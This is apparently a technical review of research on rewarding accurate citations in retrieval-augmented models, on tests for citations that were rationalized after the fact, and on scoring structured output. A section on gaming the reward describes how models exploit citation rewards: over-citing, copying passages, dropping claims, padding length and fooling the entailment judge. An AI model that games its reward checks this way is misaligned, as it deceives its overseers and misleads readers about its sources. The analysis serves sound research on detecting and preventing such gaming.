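- Qwen3-4B got worse overall. Its Trust-Score on ASQA fell from 58.2% to 55.5%, mainly because answer correctness fell from 62.5% to 51.3%. It still answered 99.6% of the questions, although only 64% were answerable. The other scores imply that its citation F1 rose by about 5 points.
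- Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered between 1% and 4% of the questions in ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5 before training, and all of them afterwards. On ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions outside the training data, it already answered 90% before training. There its Trust-Score fell from 39.6% to 30.2%.

The way GRPO computes advantages may explain how a model gets stuck answering every question. During the first stage, declining to answer is never rewarded. If the model then attempts an answer in all eight samples for an unanswerable question, and all eight are well formatted, they earn the same reward and their advantages are zero. Training cannot reinforce refusal in this case because none of the samples is a refusal.

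The first stage still helped models that reason before answering. On ExpertQA, Qwen3-8B with reasoning scored 37.8% after the first stage alone, 44.5% after the second alone and 52.6% after both. Across all the models, training raised the Trust-Score by an average of 11.5 points with reasoning and 7.0 without.

The model's reasoning and final answer sometimes disagreed. In one case the model worked out which footballer had scored the most goals, then said that it could not find the answer. An extra reward for consistency raised agreement by 8 points but lowered the Trust-Score by 1.2. Part of the problem may be that the refusal reward only compares the output's wording with a standard refusal sentence. A model can therefore earn the reward without a sound reason for refusing, and a sensible refusal in different words can count as an attempt to answer.

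### Rewards or examples from GPT-4

Sim and colleagues compared Ground-GRPO with training on Trust-Align, the dataset in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B without reasoning.

| Training | ASQA citation F1 | ASQA Trust-Score | QAMPARI citation F1 | QAMPARI Trust-Score | ELI5 citation F1 | ELI5 Trust-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-GRPO | 88.0% | 68.8% | 50.0% | 44.0% | 73.7% | 54.7% |
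| Instruction tuning | 80.7% | 70.3% | 50.9% | 60.8% | 38.7% | 43.0% |
| Instruction tuning, then DPO | 77.0% | 68.4% | 53.2% | 60.0% | 42.0% | 40.8% |
| Instruction tuning, DPO, then Ground-GRPO | 94.9% | 68.5% | 47.1% | 53.4% | 62.9% | 52.0% |

Ground-GRPO did much better than GPT-4's examples on ELI5's long explanations but much worse on QAMPARI's lists. However, Ground-GRPO worked best with Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, instruction tuning followed by DPO gave a higher Trust-Score than Ground-GRPO on all three datasets, often by more than 20 points.

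The comparison favours GPT-4's examples in one respect, because there were about 27,000 of them, while Ground-GRPO had only about 3,300 questions. Sim and colleagues also suggest that a weak model may rarely produce an answer good enough to earn a reward, whereas an example shows it what to do. This would explain why training on GPT-4's answers first and with rewards second beat the reverse order by about 15 points.

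### Rewarding a chain of evidence

A search agent may need several facts from different pages to answer a question correctly. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) reward the agent for citing all of them. Their method, Citation-aware Rubric Rewards, uses artificial questions that describe the answer through a chain of unnamed people, places and things.

Suppose the question asks which tower, built for a world's fair, came from the company of the engineer who designed the frame of a statue in New York Harbor. A language model splits the question into facts to check, called rubrics:

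1. The engineer's company built the tower.
2. The engineer designed the frame of the statue.
3. The statue stands in New York Harbor.
4. The tower was for a world's fair.

After the agent responds, a judging model and a program score each fact in three steps. The judge first checks that the response names everything the fact refers to, such as Gustave Eiffel and the Statue of Liberty. It then decides whether the text the agent saw from the cited pages supports the fact. Finally, the program starts from the agent's answer and moves from one supported fact to another when they share a name. Only the facts it reaches count.

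If the cited pages support every fact except the first, three facts pass the second step. But only the fourth is connected to the Eiffel Tower, because the link between the tower and its engineer is missing. The rubric score is therefore 1/4 instead of 3/4.

The total reward for response $i$ is

$$R_i = o_i\,(0.7 + 0.3\,\hat{r}_i)$$

where $o_i$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $\hat{r}_i$ is the rubric score divided by the highest in the group. If two correct responses have rubric scores of 2/4 and 4/4, they earn 0.85 and 1. A wrong answer earns 0 however well it cites its sources.

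When the researchers gave rubric points to wrong answers as well as correct ones, the accuracy of their 4-billion-parameter agent on GAIA, a test of general research questions, fell from 50.2% to 40.8%. Groups often contain few correct answers early in training, so a wrong answer with good citations could score above the average and training would reinforce it.

Across four benchmarks, the full method outperformed rewarding only the final answer by an average of 8.0 points for the 4-billion-parameter agent and 6.0 points for a 30-billion-parameter one. Zhang and colleagues then measured citations on questions that all the 30-billion-parameter agents had solved, each involving about ten facts. On average, the agent trained on rubrics supported 6.6 facts and connected 5.2 to its answer, while the agent rewarded only for answers supported 5.3 and connected 4.0. Even with the citation reward,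 about half the facts lacked a complete chain of evidence.

The method depends on questions that list their own conditions. A request for a report on a broad topic has no such list, so someone would have to write the rubrics another way.

### Comparing citations with a known source

If the right source is already on file, a program can check a citation without an entailment model. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, do this for individual sentences. Their model follows each sentence of its answer with the source sentences it used and a label for how it used them. From the passage about the Eiffel Tower's antenna, the three labels could apply as follows:

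- **Quotation:** "A new antenna raised the Eiffel Tower from 324 to 330 metres."
- **Compression:** "An antenna made the tower taller in 2022."
- **Inference:** "The antenna added six metres."

The reward has two parts. One compares the model's wording with a reference answer, and the other computes an F1 score between the model's source labels and those in the reference. A label counts as correct only if the document, sentence and type of use all match, so a model gets no credit for finding the right sentence but labeling an inference as a quotation.

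The trained model, based on Qwen3-8B, was much better at quoting than at inferring. A judging model scored its source labels 4.43 out of 5 for quotations, 2.45 for compressions and 1.40 for inferences. None of the 14 models tested for comparison scored above 0.79 for inferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.33 for quotations and 0.19 for inferences.

Part of this gap may come from the labels. The judge penalises a missing type, so a model that reasons correctly but labels its inference as a compression loses points for inference. Quotations are also the most common type in the training data. But inferences are harder to check as well as to label, because the supporting sentence may share few words with the claim and the reader has to supply a step of reasoning.

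Instruction tuning raised the F1 score for sources and labels from 32.5% to 50.5%, and GRPO then raised it to 51.2%. When only the document had to match, the final model scored 92.4%, so it usually found the right document but was less accurate on the exact sentence and label.

*ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to scientific papers. It hides a citation in a published paper and asks an agent to find the cited work. The agent has five actions for searching Semantic Scholar, reading results and choosing a paper, and it may choose only from its search results. The reward is 1 for choosing the cited work and 0 otherwise.

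Restricting citations to retrieved papers rules out invented references, even without training. Training on only 350 passages raised Qwen3-4B's share of correct choices from 49.4% to 59.8% on passages from later papers. Most of the gain came from better searching. The right paper appeared in the search results 68.1% of the time, up from 58.6%, and when it appeared, the agent picked it 87.7% of the time, up from 84.2%. The gain carried over to biomedical papers, where accuracy rose from 42.9% to 54.1%. A larger open model, Gemma 4 31B, reached 72.0% on the main test without this training.

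Choi and colleagues did not check whether the chosen paper supports the claim. The model is rewarded for repeating an author's wrong citation and gets no reward for choosing a different paper that supports the claim equally well. They also did not compare GRPO with instruction tuning on successful searches, so a simpler method might have produced the same gain.

### How a model can game the reward

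Training raises the score that the reward program computes, but the model can sometimes raise that score without citing better. Researchers have tested the countermeasures for some known exploits more thoroughly than for others.

If a reward checks only whether the cited passages together support a sentence, the model can cite every passage without penalty. Suppose it has five passages and only one supports the sentence. Huang and colleagues' reward for supported sentences is 0.2 whether the model cites only that passage or all five. Their precision reward adds 0.2 for the supporting passage and subtracts 0.8 for the other four, so the total is 0.4 for citing only the supporting passage and −0.4 for citing all five.

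Precision rose during training, by 8 points on ASQA and 15 on ELI5. Models trained without either citation reward had a precision of 68% instead of 75% on ASQA and 43% instead of 56% on ELI5. The researchers did not remove the precision reward on its own, so its separate effect is unknown. The countermeasure also did not eliminate redundant citations, which made up 32% of the citation errors in 30 answers they inspected from the finished model. Zhang and colleagues instead read at most 20 cited pages per response. Their trained agent cited an average of only 4.3 pages, so the limit may have had little effect.

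A sentence copied from a passage is almost certain to pass an entailment check. Huang and colleagues noticed that their models' answers followed the wording of the passages more closely after training. The usual way to discourage copying is to add a separate reward for the answer's content. When Wei and colleagues removed this reward from GenProve, the F1 score for sources rose from 51.2% to 60.3%, but word overlap with the reference answer, measured by BLEU, fell from 42.2 to 24.6.

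This shows that a source reward alone can make the answer worse, though a fall in BLEU does not prove that the model was copying. A content reward also cannot prevent copying when the copied text contains the expected answer. For example, Ground-GRPO would give the full reward to a sentence copied from passage 2.

A model can improve its citation score by leaving out claims that are hard to support. After Qwen3-8B had learned from GPT-4's answers, Ground-GRPO raised its citation F1 on ASQA from 77.0% to 94.9% but lowered its answer correctness from 63.2% to 47.6%. Sim and colleagues suggest that the strict reward leads the model to give only one or two high-confidence answers, even when the passages contain more. Exact matching may also explain some of the drop, because it rejects correct answers that are worded slightly differently.

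Subtracting points for missing facts can reduce omissions. When Huang and colleagues removed the reward for facts but kept the two for citations, the share of expected items that the model listed on QAMPARI fell from 17.5% to 12.6%, while citation quality hardly changed. On ASQA, removing the reward for facts made almost no difference, but removing the citation rewards instead lowered citation recall from 77.7% to 49.5%.

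Rewarding coverage creates the opposite temptation, to write as much as possible. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, work on long answers. Their program extracts facts from the retrieved pages, merges them into a checklist and rewards the share that the answer covers. If the answer's length $l$ exceeds a limit $l_0$, the program reduces its score $s$ to

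$$r = s \cdot \exp\!\left[-k\left(\frac{l - l_0}{\tau}\right)^{m}\right]$$

where $k$, $\tau$ and $m$ control how fast the reward falls. Suppose the limit is 500 words, with $\tau = 500$, $k = 1$ and $m = 2$. A 750-word answer that covers 8 of 10 facts would earn 0.8 × 0.78, or 0.62. A 500-word answer that covers 7 would earn 0.70 and win.

On LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers, the model included 72.8% of the expected facts with the length penalty and 56.2% without it. Without the penalty, answers grew longer while the reward barely changed. Wang and colleagues call this reward hacking, although successful reward hacking should have raised the reward. The method does not reward citations, so it would have to be combined with one of the other methods to control them.

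**Exploiting the entailment model.** A model can also learn to write unsupported claims that the entailment model accepts, which could inflate its score. Suppose 70% of claims are supported, and the entailment model accepts 90% of supported claims and rejects 90% of unsupported ones. The measured score, which is the share of claims accepted, is then 66%. If training teaches the model to phrase unsupported claims so that only 60% of them are rejected, the score rises to 75%, even though the share of supported claims is still 70%.

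None of these studies measured how much of its gain came from such claims. Huang and colleagues trained and scored their models with the same entailment model, so some of their gain could have come from such claims. When they inspected 30 answers, 63% of the citation errors were misreadings of the cited passages, which an entailment model can miss. Zhang and colleagues found that their judge assessed 95.1% of 164 facts correctly, but they took these facts from an agent that had not yet trained against the judge. The judge could be less accurate on responses from an agent that had.

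One countermeasure is to reduce the reward for passing a check by luck. The connection step in Zhang and colleagues' method does this by giving no reward for a well-supported fact about the wrong person unless it leads to the answer. When they removed the step, their agent learned to collect such facts, and its accuracy on GAIA fell from 50.2% to 44.0%. The step cannot catch the judge's mistakes about facts connected to the answer.

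GenProve and ATTRICITE compare citations with a stored reference, so their rewards don't use an entailment model. Human raters also ranked GenProve above the other models, which is some evidence that its gains were real. But this comparison with a reference works only for questions whose sources someone has already identified. For other questions, people could check samples from before and after training against the cited passages. If the automatic score rose more than the human score, the difference would show how much of the gain came from the entailment model's mistakes.

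## Testing whether the model used the source it cites

The citation rewards described so far cannot detect post-rationalization. A model that writes the Eiffel Tower's height from memory and then cites passage 2 gets the same reward as a model that took the height from that passage.

Wallat and colleagues consider a citation faithful only if the cited passage supports the claim and had a causal effect on it. A passage can meet either condition without meeting the other.

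| | Passage affected the claim | Passage did not affect the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Passage supports the claim** | Faithful | Supported but post-rationalized |
| **Passage does not support it** | Misread source | Unsupported and post-rationalized |

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds sources that caused the model to make it. If a model misreads passage 2 and gives the height as 324 metres, the passage caused the claim without supporting it, and pointing to it would help a reader find the mistake.

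Whether a model used the source it cites matters when the source changes. Suppose one model relies on passage 2 and another answers from memory. At first, both write 330 metres and cite the passage, so nobody can tell them apart from their answers. If the tower gains another antenna and someone updates the passage to 336 metres, the first model will change its answer, but the second may still write 330 and cite passage 2.

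Wallat and colleagues derive two testable consequences. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited passage, the model should change its statement or draw on something else, such as another passage or its memory. If someone adds irrelevant material to the prompt and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

### The planting test

The planting test checks the second consequence. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, run it in four steps:

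1. Give the model a question and five passages, and record its answer. Every sentence must end with exactly one citation.
2. Copy four consecutive words from a cited sentence and append them to a passage that the answer did not cite for that sentence.
3. Run the model again with the same prompt.
4. Find the sentence in the new answer that best matches the original one, and see whether it now cites the altered passage.

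In one example, the researchers asked the model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, an article about him. Passage 4 was a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The researchers appended the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to passage 4 and asked again. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

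Wallat and colleagues first ran this test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model from Cohere. It cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when that passage was relevant but previously uncited, and in 12% when it was a random document. Khan and Bhuyan's later study found much lower rates, partly because their prompt allows only one citation per sentence, so the altered passage has to replace the original. Command R+ could cite several passages for one statement, so the altered passage only had to be added to the list. Wallat and colleagues also counted only cases where the copied statement reappeared in the new answer.

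A citation that moves shows that a few matching words can determine which passage the model cites. It does not show that the answer came from memory, because the model could have taken Ledger's name from passage 1 both times and attached the wrong passage number the second time. The citation may also be unfaithful when it doesn't move, if the model answered from memory and the original passage was the better match. The rate therefore measures how easily planted words redirect citations, and the share of unfaithful citations in ordinary answers could be higher or lower.

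Evidence from inside a model also points to shallow matching. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one. They copied internal values from one run into the other to find which values switched the citation on or off. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal state at the answer was not among the strongest influences, which suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes. But the researchers did not trace how the model produced the answer, and they studied only one model, with one document at a time.

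Presentation affects citations in a much stronger model too. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) took saved searches by a GPT-5.4 agent and found pairs of pages that supported the same fact. They rewrote one page of each pair twice, once as plain prose and once with headings and lists, and had the model write an answer using each version. The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer than the plain one, while the competing page received about the same number either way. The versions also differed somewhat in wording, so formatting may not be the only cause.

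### The control without planted words

A model might cite the altered passage even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract a control rate:

$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{no words planted})$$

The control depends on where the researchers add the words. In the main version of the test, they add them to a retrieved passage that the answer did not cite. Removing the words restores the original prompt exactly. The researchers used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so the model repeats its original answer and the control rate is zero.

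Most deployed models instead choose tokens partly at random, so the control is no longer guaranteed to be zero. When Selvam and Ghosh repeated identical runs, 15% of the decisions on whether to cite a given page changed. A planting test on such a model would need repeated runs without planted words to measure this random variation.

In a second version, the researchers replace an uncited passage with one from an unrelated question and plant the words there. The model might cite the new passage even without the planted words, so the researchers measured how often this happened. It occurred in only 17 of 7,625 cases (0.2%).

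The control matters most when the researchers plant words in a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. Suppose an answer cites passage 1 for the tower's completion date and passage 2 for its height. The researchers plant words from the answer's sentence about height in passage 1 and check whether the new answer cites passage 1 anywhere. It probably will, because passage 1 is still the source for the completion date.

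By this count, the baseline model cited the altered passage in 79% to 90% of cases. Without planted words the rate was 100%, because the researchers had chosen passages that the answer already cited. The attributable rate was therefore −10 to −21 percentage points. Counting only citations for the sentence that supplied the words gave 11% to 20%, although three of the four datasets had too few questions of this kind for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues reported 55% for their version of this test, but they describe counting citations for the copied statement, so the same artefact may not explain their figure.

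### Search agents rewarded for correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan used the test to check whether training a model to answer correctly also makes its citations more faithful. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it with RLVR: Search-R1, which used PPO, and ReSearch and R-Search, which used GRPO. All four models started from the same weights, so differences between them must come from the later training.

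About 500 questions came from each of four datasets. NQ contains questions that people typed into Google, and QAMPARI contains questions whose answers are lists. HAGRID and RAGTruth pair questions with source passages, from Wikipedia and the web respectively. The researchers turned off the agents' own searching and gave every model the same five passages from a keyword search. The table shows how often planted words in an uncited passage moved the citation. Each figure is based on 281 to 879 cited sentences.

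| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent was detectably better than the model it came from. The only statistically significant difference of the 12 was on RAGTruth, where R-Search was 3.0 points worse (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8). R-Search was also worse on the other three datasets, but those differences could be due to chance. The RAGTruth difference shrank to 1.8 points with passages from unrelated questions and to 2.3 points when a citation anywhere in the answer counted, and neither was significant.

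The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 7 points. On NQ, where the baseline rate is 14%, a 7-point improvement would halve the rate, so the experiment could have missed a drop to 11%. On RAGTruth, a 7-point improvement is impossible because the baseline is only 2.9%. But that dataset has more sentences, which makes the intervals narrow enough to rule out a drop of more than about 0.7 points for Search-R1 and ReSearch.

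Rates were also far lower on RAGTruth than on the other datasets for every model. Its passages come from the web and its answers are longer, but the comparison does not show which difference matters. A model's rate on one dataset is a poor guide to its rate on another.

### Does the reward explain the result?

Khan and Bhuyan attribute the result to the agents' rewards. The reward compares the final answer with a reference, and R-Search also earns credit for steps in its search. Two answers that differ only in their citations earn the same reward, so training does not favour the right citation. The agents also trained in their own tagged format, not with the bracketed citations the test requires.

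This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the reward. The agents had additional training, new data about searching and reinforcement learning, which the baseline did not. Two of these differences could have had opposite effects that cancelled out. Instruction tuning on the same data without reinforcement learning would separate the effect of the data from that of the method. Testing the reward itself would require training the same agent with and without a reward for citations.

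The agents also couldn't search, although they were trained to search over several turns. An agent that would normally run another query had to answer from the five passages or decline. Citations might be more faithful when an agent has looked for a particular fact and found it, but this experiment could not detect that.

A model may also cite the altered passage because it was instructed to answer using only the passages, and the altered one now contains words from the claim. If the planted words were "is now 330 metres tall", citing that passage would be reasonable. The four words about Ledger do not name the role, so following instructions is a weaker explanation in that case. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but did not inspect a sample of cases to see how often it applies. It makes the absolute rates more doubtful than the comparison between the four models, since all of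 them received the same instructions.

The planted words always came at the end of a passage, so a bias toward text in that position could also raise the rates. In the fifth passage, they came right before the question.

### Which answers the test could use

The test covers only questions that a model answered in the required format. A model could decline by replying "I don't know", and the researchers dropped the whole answer if any sentence lacked exactly one citation. These are the combined figures for all 1,999 questions, calculated from the paper's counts:

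| Model | Declined | Correct format, of those answered | Questions left to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 25% | 82% | 61% |
| Search-R1 | 36% | 77% | 49% |
| ReSearch | 26% | 85% | 62% |
| R-Search | 22% | 88% | 68% |

The counts show that only Search-R1 lost more questions than the baseline at both stages, although the paper's text says this of the agents in general. ReSearch was close to the baseline, and R-Search declined to answer less often than the baseline and followed the format better on every dataset.

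These differences could bias the comparison. If Search-R1 skipped the questions that are hardest to cite, its rates look too good. R-Search may look worse because it attempted questions that the baseline skipped. On RAGTruth, it had 346 usable answers, compared with the baseline's 291. If it matched the baseline's rate of 2.9% on 291 of these questions, planted words would have had to move about 22% of the citations in the other 55 to produce its overall rate of 5.9%. That gap is large, so skipped questions probably explain only part of the difference. Comparing the models only on questions that both answered in the right format would remove most of this doubt.

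### Penalising citations that follow planted words

Khan and Bhuyan propose adding the planting test to the reward. After the model answers, the training program plants some of its words in an uncited passage, runs the model again and subtracts a penalty if the citation moves:

$$r' = r - \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[\text{citation moves to the altered passage}]$$

Here $r$ is the usual reward for a correct answer and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The check doesn't require a judging model, but it requires a second answer for each answer it tests. Khan and Bhuyan have not trained a model this way.

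A model could avoid the penalty without citing more faithfully. If it cited passage 1 for every sentence, the program would always plant the words in a different passage and the citation would never change. A reward for citation support would prevent this. The model could also learn to ignore planted words at the end of a passage, so the program would have to vary their position and form. The penalty would also teach the model to disregard good evidence when the planted words make the passage support the claim.

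A penalty can have an effect only if the model triggers it during training. In *HERALD*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) strengthened a penalty for citing passages that the agent never retrieved, and citation precision rose by 2.0 points. But the agent cited such passages in only 18 of 58,368 training runs, so the penalty may not have caused the gain. The planting penalty would apply far more often, given that planted words moved 9% to 15% of the baseline's citations on Wikipedia questions.

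### Altering the source

Another test changes the evidence. *Cited but Unused* used it for the results given earlier, replacing a value, usually a year, with a false one throughout the passages. If the model's new answer still gave the original value, it counted as coming from memory. On ASQA questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered from memory in 8.2% of the cases that the test could decide. Among the Qwen models, the rate ranged from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 15.7%.

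Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the baseline in the planting experiment, therefore took the value from the passages more than 90% of the time. When planted words change which passage the model cites, its answer may still have come from one of the passages but been given the wrong citation number. The two experiments used different questions and prompts, so finding out how often this happens would require running both tests on the same answers.

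The result also depends on how far the new value is from the true one. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate was 4.6% when the year was changed by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it was changed by 120 to 200. A model may answer from the passage when the error is plausible and from memory when it is absurd. In 26% of its answers, the largest Qwen model gave both the false value and the true one and disputed the source.

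As with planting, a flaw in the procedure inflated the first results. The researchers at first changed the text of each passage but not its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" still showed the true year, so a model that read the year in the title seemed to be using its memory. The rates fell by roughly half after the researchers corrected this and dropped questions that themselves contained the value.

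An entailment model could not tell claims from memory apart from claims based on the passages because it missed changed numbers. None of the 35 passages that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cited for claims from memory contained the claimed value. *Cited but Unused* instead attributes the failure to models choosing citations that agree with what they wrote. That explanation applies to ordinary passages, where even a perfect support check would accept a post-rationalized citation, but not to this experiment.

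The best detector compared the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the passages. It did better than chance, but at most 45% of the claims it flagged came from memory, because a model that can produce a value from memory may still take it from the passages. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could produce the right value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of them.

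Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) ran a similar test on legal reasoning in *Cited but Not Consulted*. They kept the facts of a case fixed, replaced the legal authority in question with an unrelated one, and checked whether the verdict changed. Seven open models named the correct authority in 67% to 100% of their answers. Their verdicts changed in 30% to 77% of cases on two sets of court decisions, and in at most 22% on a task that involved choosing a precedent's holding.

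An unchanged verdict can be correct, because two laws can lead to the same outcome. In the precedent task, the researchers replaced only the case name, so a careful reader might also have kept the same answer. The main comparisons used only 30 cases per model.

### Removing the source

The most direct test is to delete the cited passage and see whether the model still makes the claim. ContextCite, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, deletes many random combinations of sentences from the prompt and records the probability the model assigns to its original statement each time. It then fits a simple linear model to score each sentence by how much it raised that probability. In one case, 32 such deletions were enough to score 98 sentences.

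Deletion works poorly when the same fact is available elsewhere. If two passages give 1889 as the completion date, removing either one has little effect on the answer, even if the model relied on it. The same happens when the model can give the date from memory. In *Cited but Unused*, ContextCite was no better than chance at identifying whether a claim came from memory or from the passages, a task it was not designed for.

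Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turned deletion into a reward. Let $C$ be the full context, $E$ the cited sentences and $s$ the statement. The first part of the reward measures how much the statement's probability drops without the cited sentences, and the second how well it holds up with only those sentences:

$$\underbrace{\log p(s \mid C) - \log p(s \mid C \setminus E)}_{\text{drop}} + \underbrace{\log p(s \mid E) - \log p(s \mid C)}_{\text{hold}} = \log \frac{p(s \mid E)}{p(s \mid C \setminus E)}$$

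Suppose the model gives "330 metres" a probability of 0.7 with passage 2 alone and 0.2 without it. The reward for citing passage 2 is log(0.7/0.2), or 1.25. If the probability is 0.2 with passage 1 alone and 0.8 without it, the reward for citing passage 1 is −1.39. But if the model has learned the height so well that the probability is always 0.8, the reward is 0 for every citation and doesn't distinguish good citations from bad ones.

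The researchers kept each statement fixed, sampled ten possible citations for it and chose the one with the highest reward. They also used a variant of DPO to train the model to prefer these citations to its original ones. For an 8-billion-parameter model already tuned to cite, average citation F1 on five long-document tasks rose from 73.8% to 77.5% with selection, 77.9% with training and 79.1% with both.

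GPT-4o judged whether the cited text supported the statements, so these scores measure support and do not measure whether the citations became more faithful. The method also does not change the statement, so it can identify the sentences the statement depends on but cannot make the model depend on its sources.

The selected citations were also slightly longer than the originals, so a model trained on them learned to cite more text. On one dataset, its F1 fell from 64.1% to 60.5%. The researchers then added random nearby sentences to the shorter rejected citations so that length no longer distinguished them from the selected ones, and F1 rose to 71.5%.

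*DeFacto* (2025) trains a model to rely on evidence when answering questions about images by deleting the relevant part of the image. Its GRPO reward favours a correct answer when that part is visible. When it is missing, the model gets a reward for answering "Unknown" and a penalty for any guess. The penalty is larger if the guess is correct, since the model must have produced it without the evidence. Applied to documents, the same rule would teach a model to withhold correct answers that its sources don't contain. That suits a system that must answer only from its sources, but it would make a general assistant less useful.

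## How to score structured output

Scoring structured output takes five checks, and each one matters only if the output has passed the one before:

1. Does the text parse as JSON?
2. Does it satisfy the schema?
3. Do the required fields contain values?
4. Are the values right?
5. Is the whole record right?

A program can run the first two checks without a reference answer because they concern only form, as do instruction-following tests such as IFEval. The last two checks need a reference answer.

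The third check is easy to overlook. JSON Schema treats a field as optional unless the schema lists it as required, so an empty object, `{}`, can be valid. A required field may also allow null, which means "no value". If the Eiffel Tower schema allowed null, an answer with null for both the year and the height would pass validation without giving the user either fact.

Null is the right answer when the source has no value for a field. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes omissions, which leave out a value that the source contains, from hallucinations, which fill a field that should be empty.

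### What each rate is computed over

In an invented example, a model extracts 100 records of ten fields each from a source that contains a value for every field. Of the 100 outputs, 99 parse and 98 satisfy the schema. The 98 valid records have 980 fields, of which 970 contain a value and 931 (95% of the 980) contain the right one.

| Rate | Over all outputs | Over valid outputs only |
|---|---|---|
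| Parse rate | 99 of 100 (99%) | – |
| Schema compliance | 98 of 100 (98%) | – |
| Fields filled | 970 of 1,000 (97%) | 970 of 980 (99%) |
| Value accuracy | 931 of 1,000 (93%) | 931 of 980 (95%) |
| Records wholly right | about 59 of 100 (59%) | about 59 of 98 (60%) |

The last row assumes that errors are independent. A valid record is then wholly right with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. In general, if a share $v$ of outputs is valid and a share $a$ of their fields is right, the share of $k$-field records that are wholly right is

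$$v \cdot a^k$$

With 50 fields per record instead of ten, the share of fully correct records would fall to about 8% if errors were independent, but real errors often cluster. The 49 wrong values in the example could fall in as few as five records or as many as 49, so between 49 and 93 of the 100 records could be fully correct.

Leaving out the two invalid outputs makes little difference here, but it can reverse a ranking when failures are common. Suppose a second model returns only 60 valid records and gets 98% of their fields right. It scores 3 points higher than the first model on valid outputs but produces only 588 correct values, compared with 931. One way to keep failures in the count is to replace each invalid output with an empty table, as *Evaluating Structured Information Extraction with Open Models* (2026) does.

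The parse rate depends on how strict the parser is. *STAGE* (2026) takes the first complete JSON object in a response and ignores the text around it. With this parser, 99.5% to 100% of the outputs from Qwen3-4B parse. A stricter parser would reject any response that opens with "Here is the JSON".

### The Structured Output Benchmark

For the Structured Output Benchmark, published in April 2026, Singh and colleagues break each record into its individual values and compute

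$$\text{value accuracy} = \frac{\text{values that exactly match the reference}}{\text{values in the reference}}$$

Output that doesn't parse or violates the schema scores 0, so failures stay in the denominator. The averages give harder schemas more weight. The table shows the model with the highest value accuracy on each kind of source.

| Source | Best model | Schema compliance | Value accuracy | With partial credit | Records wholly right |
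|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 88.4% | 52.6% |
| Scanned documents (images) | Gemma 4 31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 83.7% | 11.3% |
| Meetings (audio) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% | 46.4% | at most 0.9% |

Schema compliance is well above value accuracy in every row. Many of the meeting answers are free-form phrases, and partial credit for shared words nearly doubles the 23.7% score, so the other 76% of values were not necessarily false. The meeting transcripts are also about eight times as long as the Wikipedia passages and have harder schemas, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of speech.

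Another rule affects incomplete lists. Suppose the reference is a list of four names and the model returns only the first three, all correct. The formula gives 75%. For text, Singh and colleagues set the score to 0 when a record's structure differs too much from the reference, as it would here. For scanned documents and meetings, they use a milder penalty, which would leave this record with 68%. The low scores on meetings were therefore computed under the more lenient rule.

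Interfaze's *Structured Output Benchmark (SOB) Leaderboard* lists 29 models, including later models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The best value accuracy on text has risen only to 84.5%, achieved by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the same models still lead on the other two sources. All models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so they might do better in normal use. Interfaze also ranks its own model on the list.

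### ExtractBench and large schemas

Ferguson and colleagues at Contextual AI tested much larger schemas in February 2026. They gave 35 PDF documents and five schemas to six models: GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The largest schema, for the financial reports of US companies, has 369 fields. No model produced a valid output for any of the seven financial reports.

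The strict parser accounts for part of this result. Of the 42 failures on these reports, 20 were due to a comma before a closing brace, which JSON forbids but a more forgiving parser would accept. Another 19 responses were empty. Nobody knows how many of the outputs with a stray comma would have satisfied the schema, or how many of their values were right.

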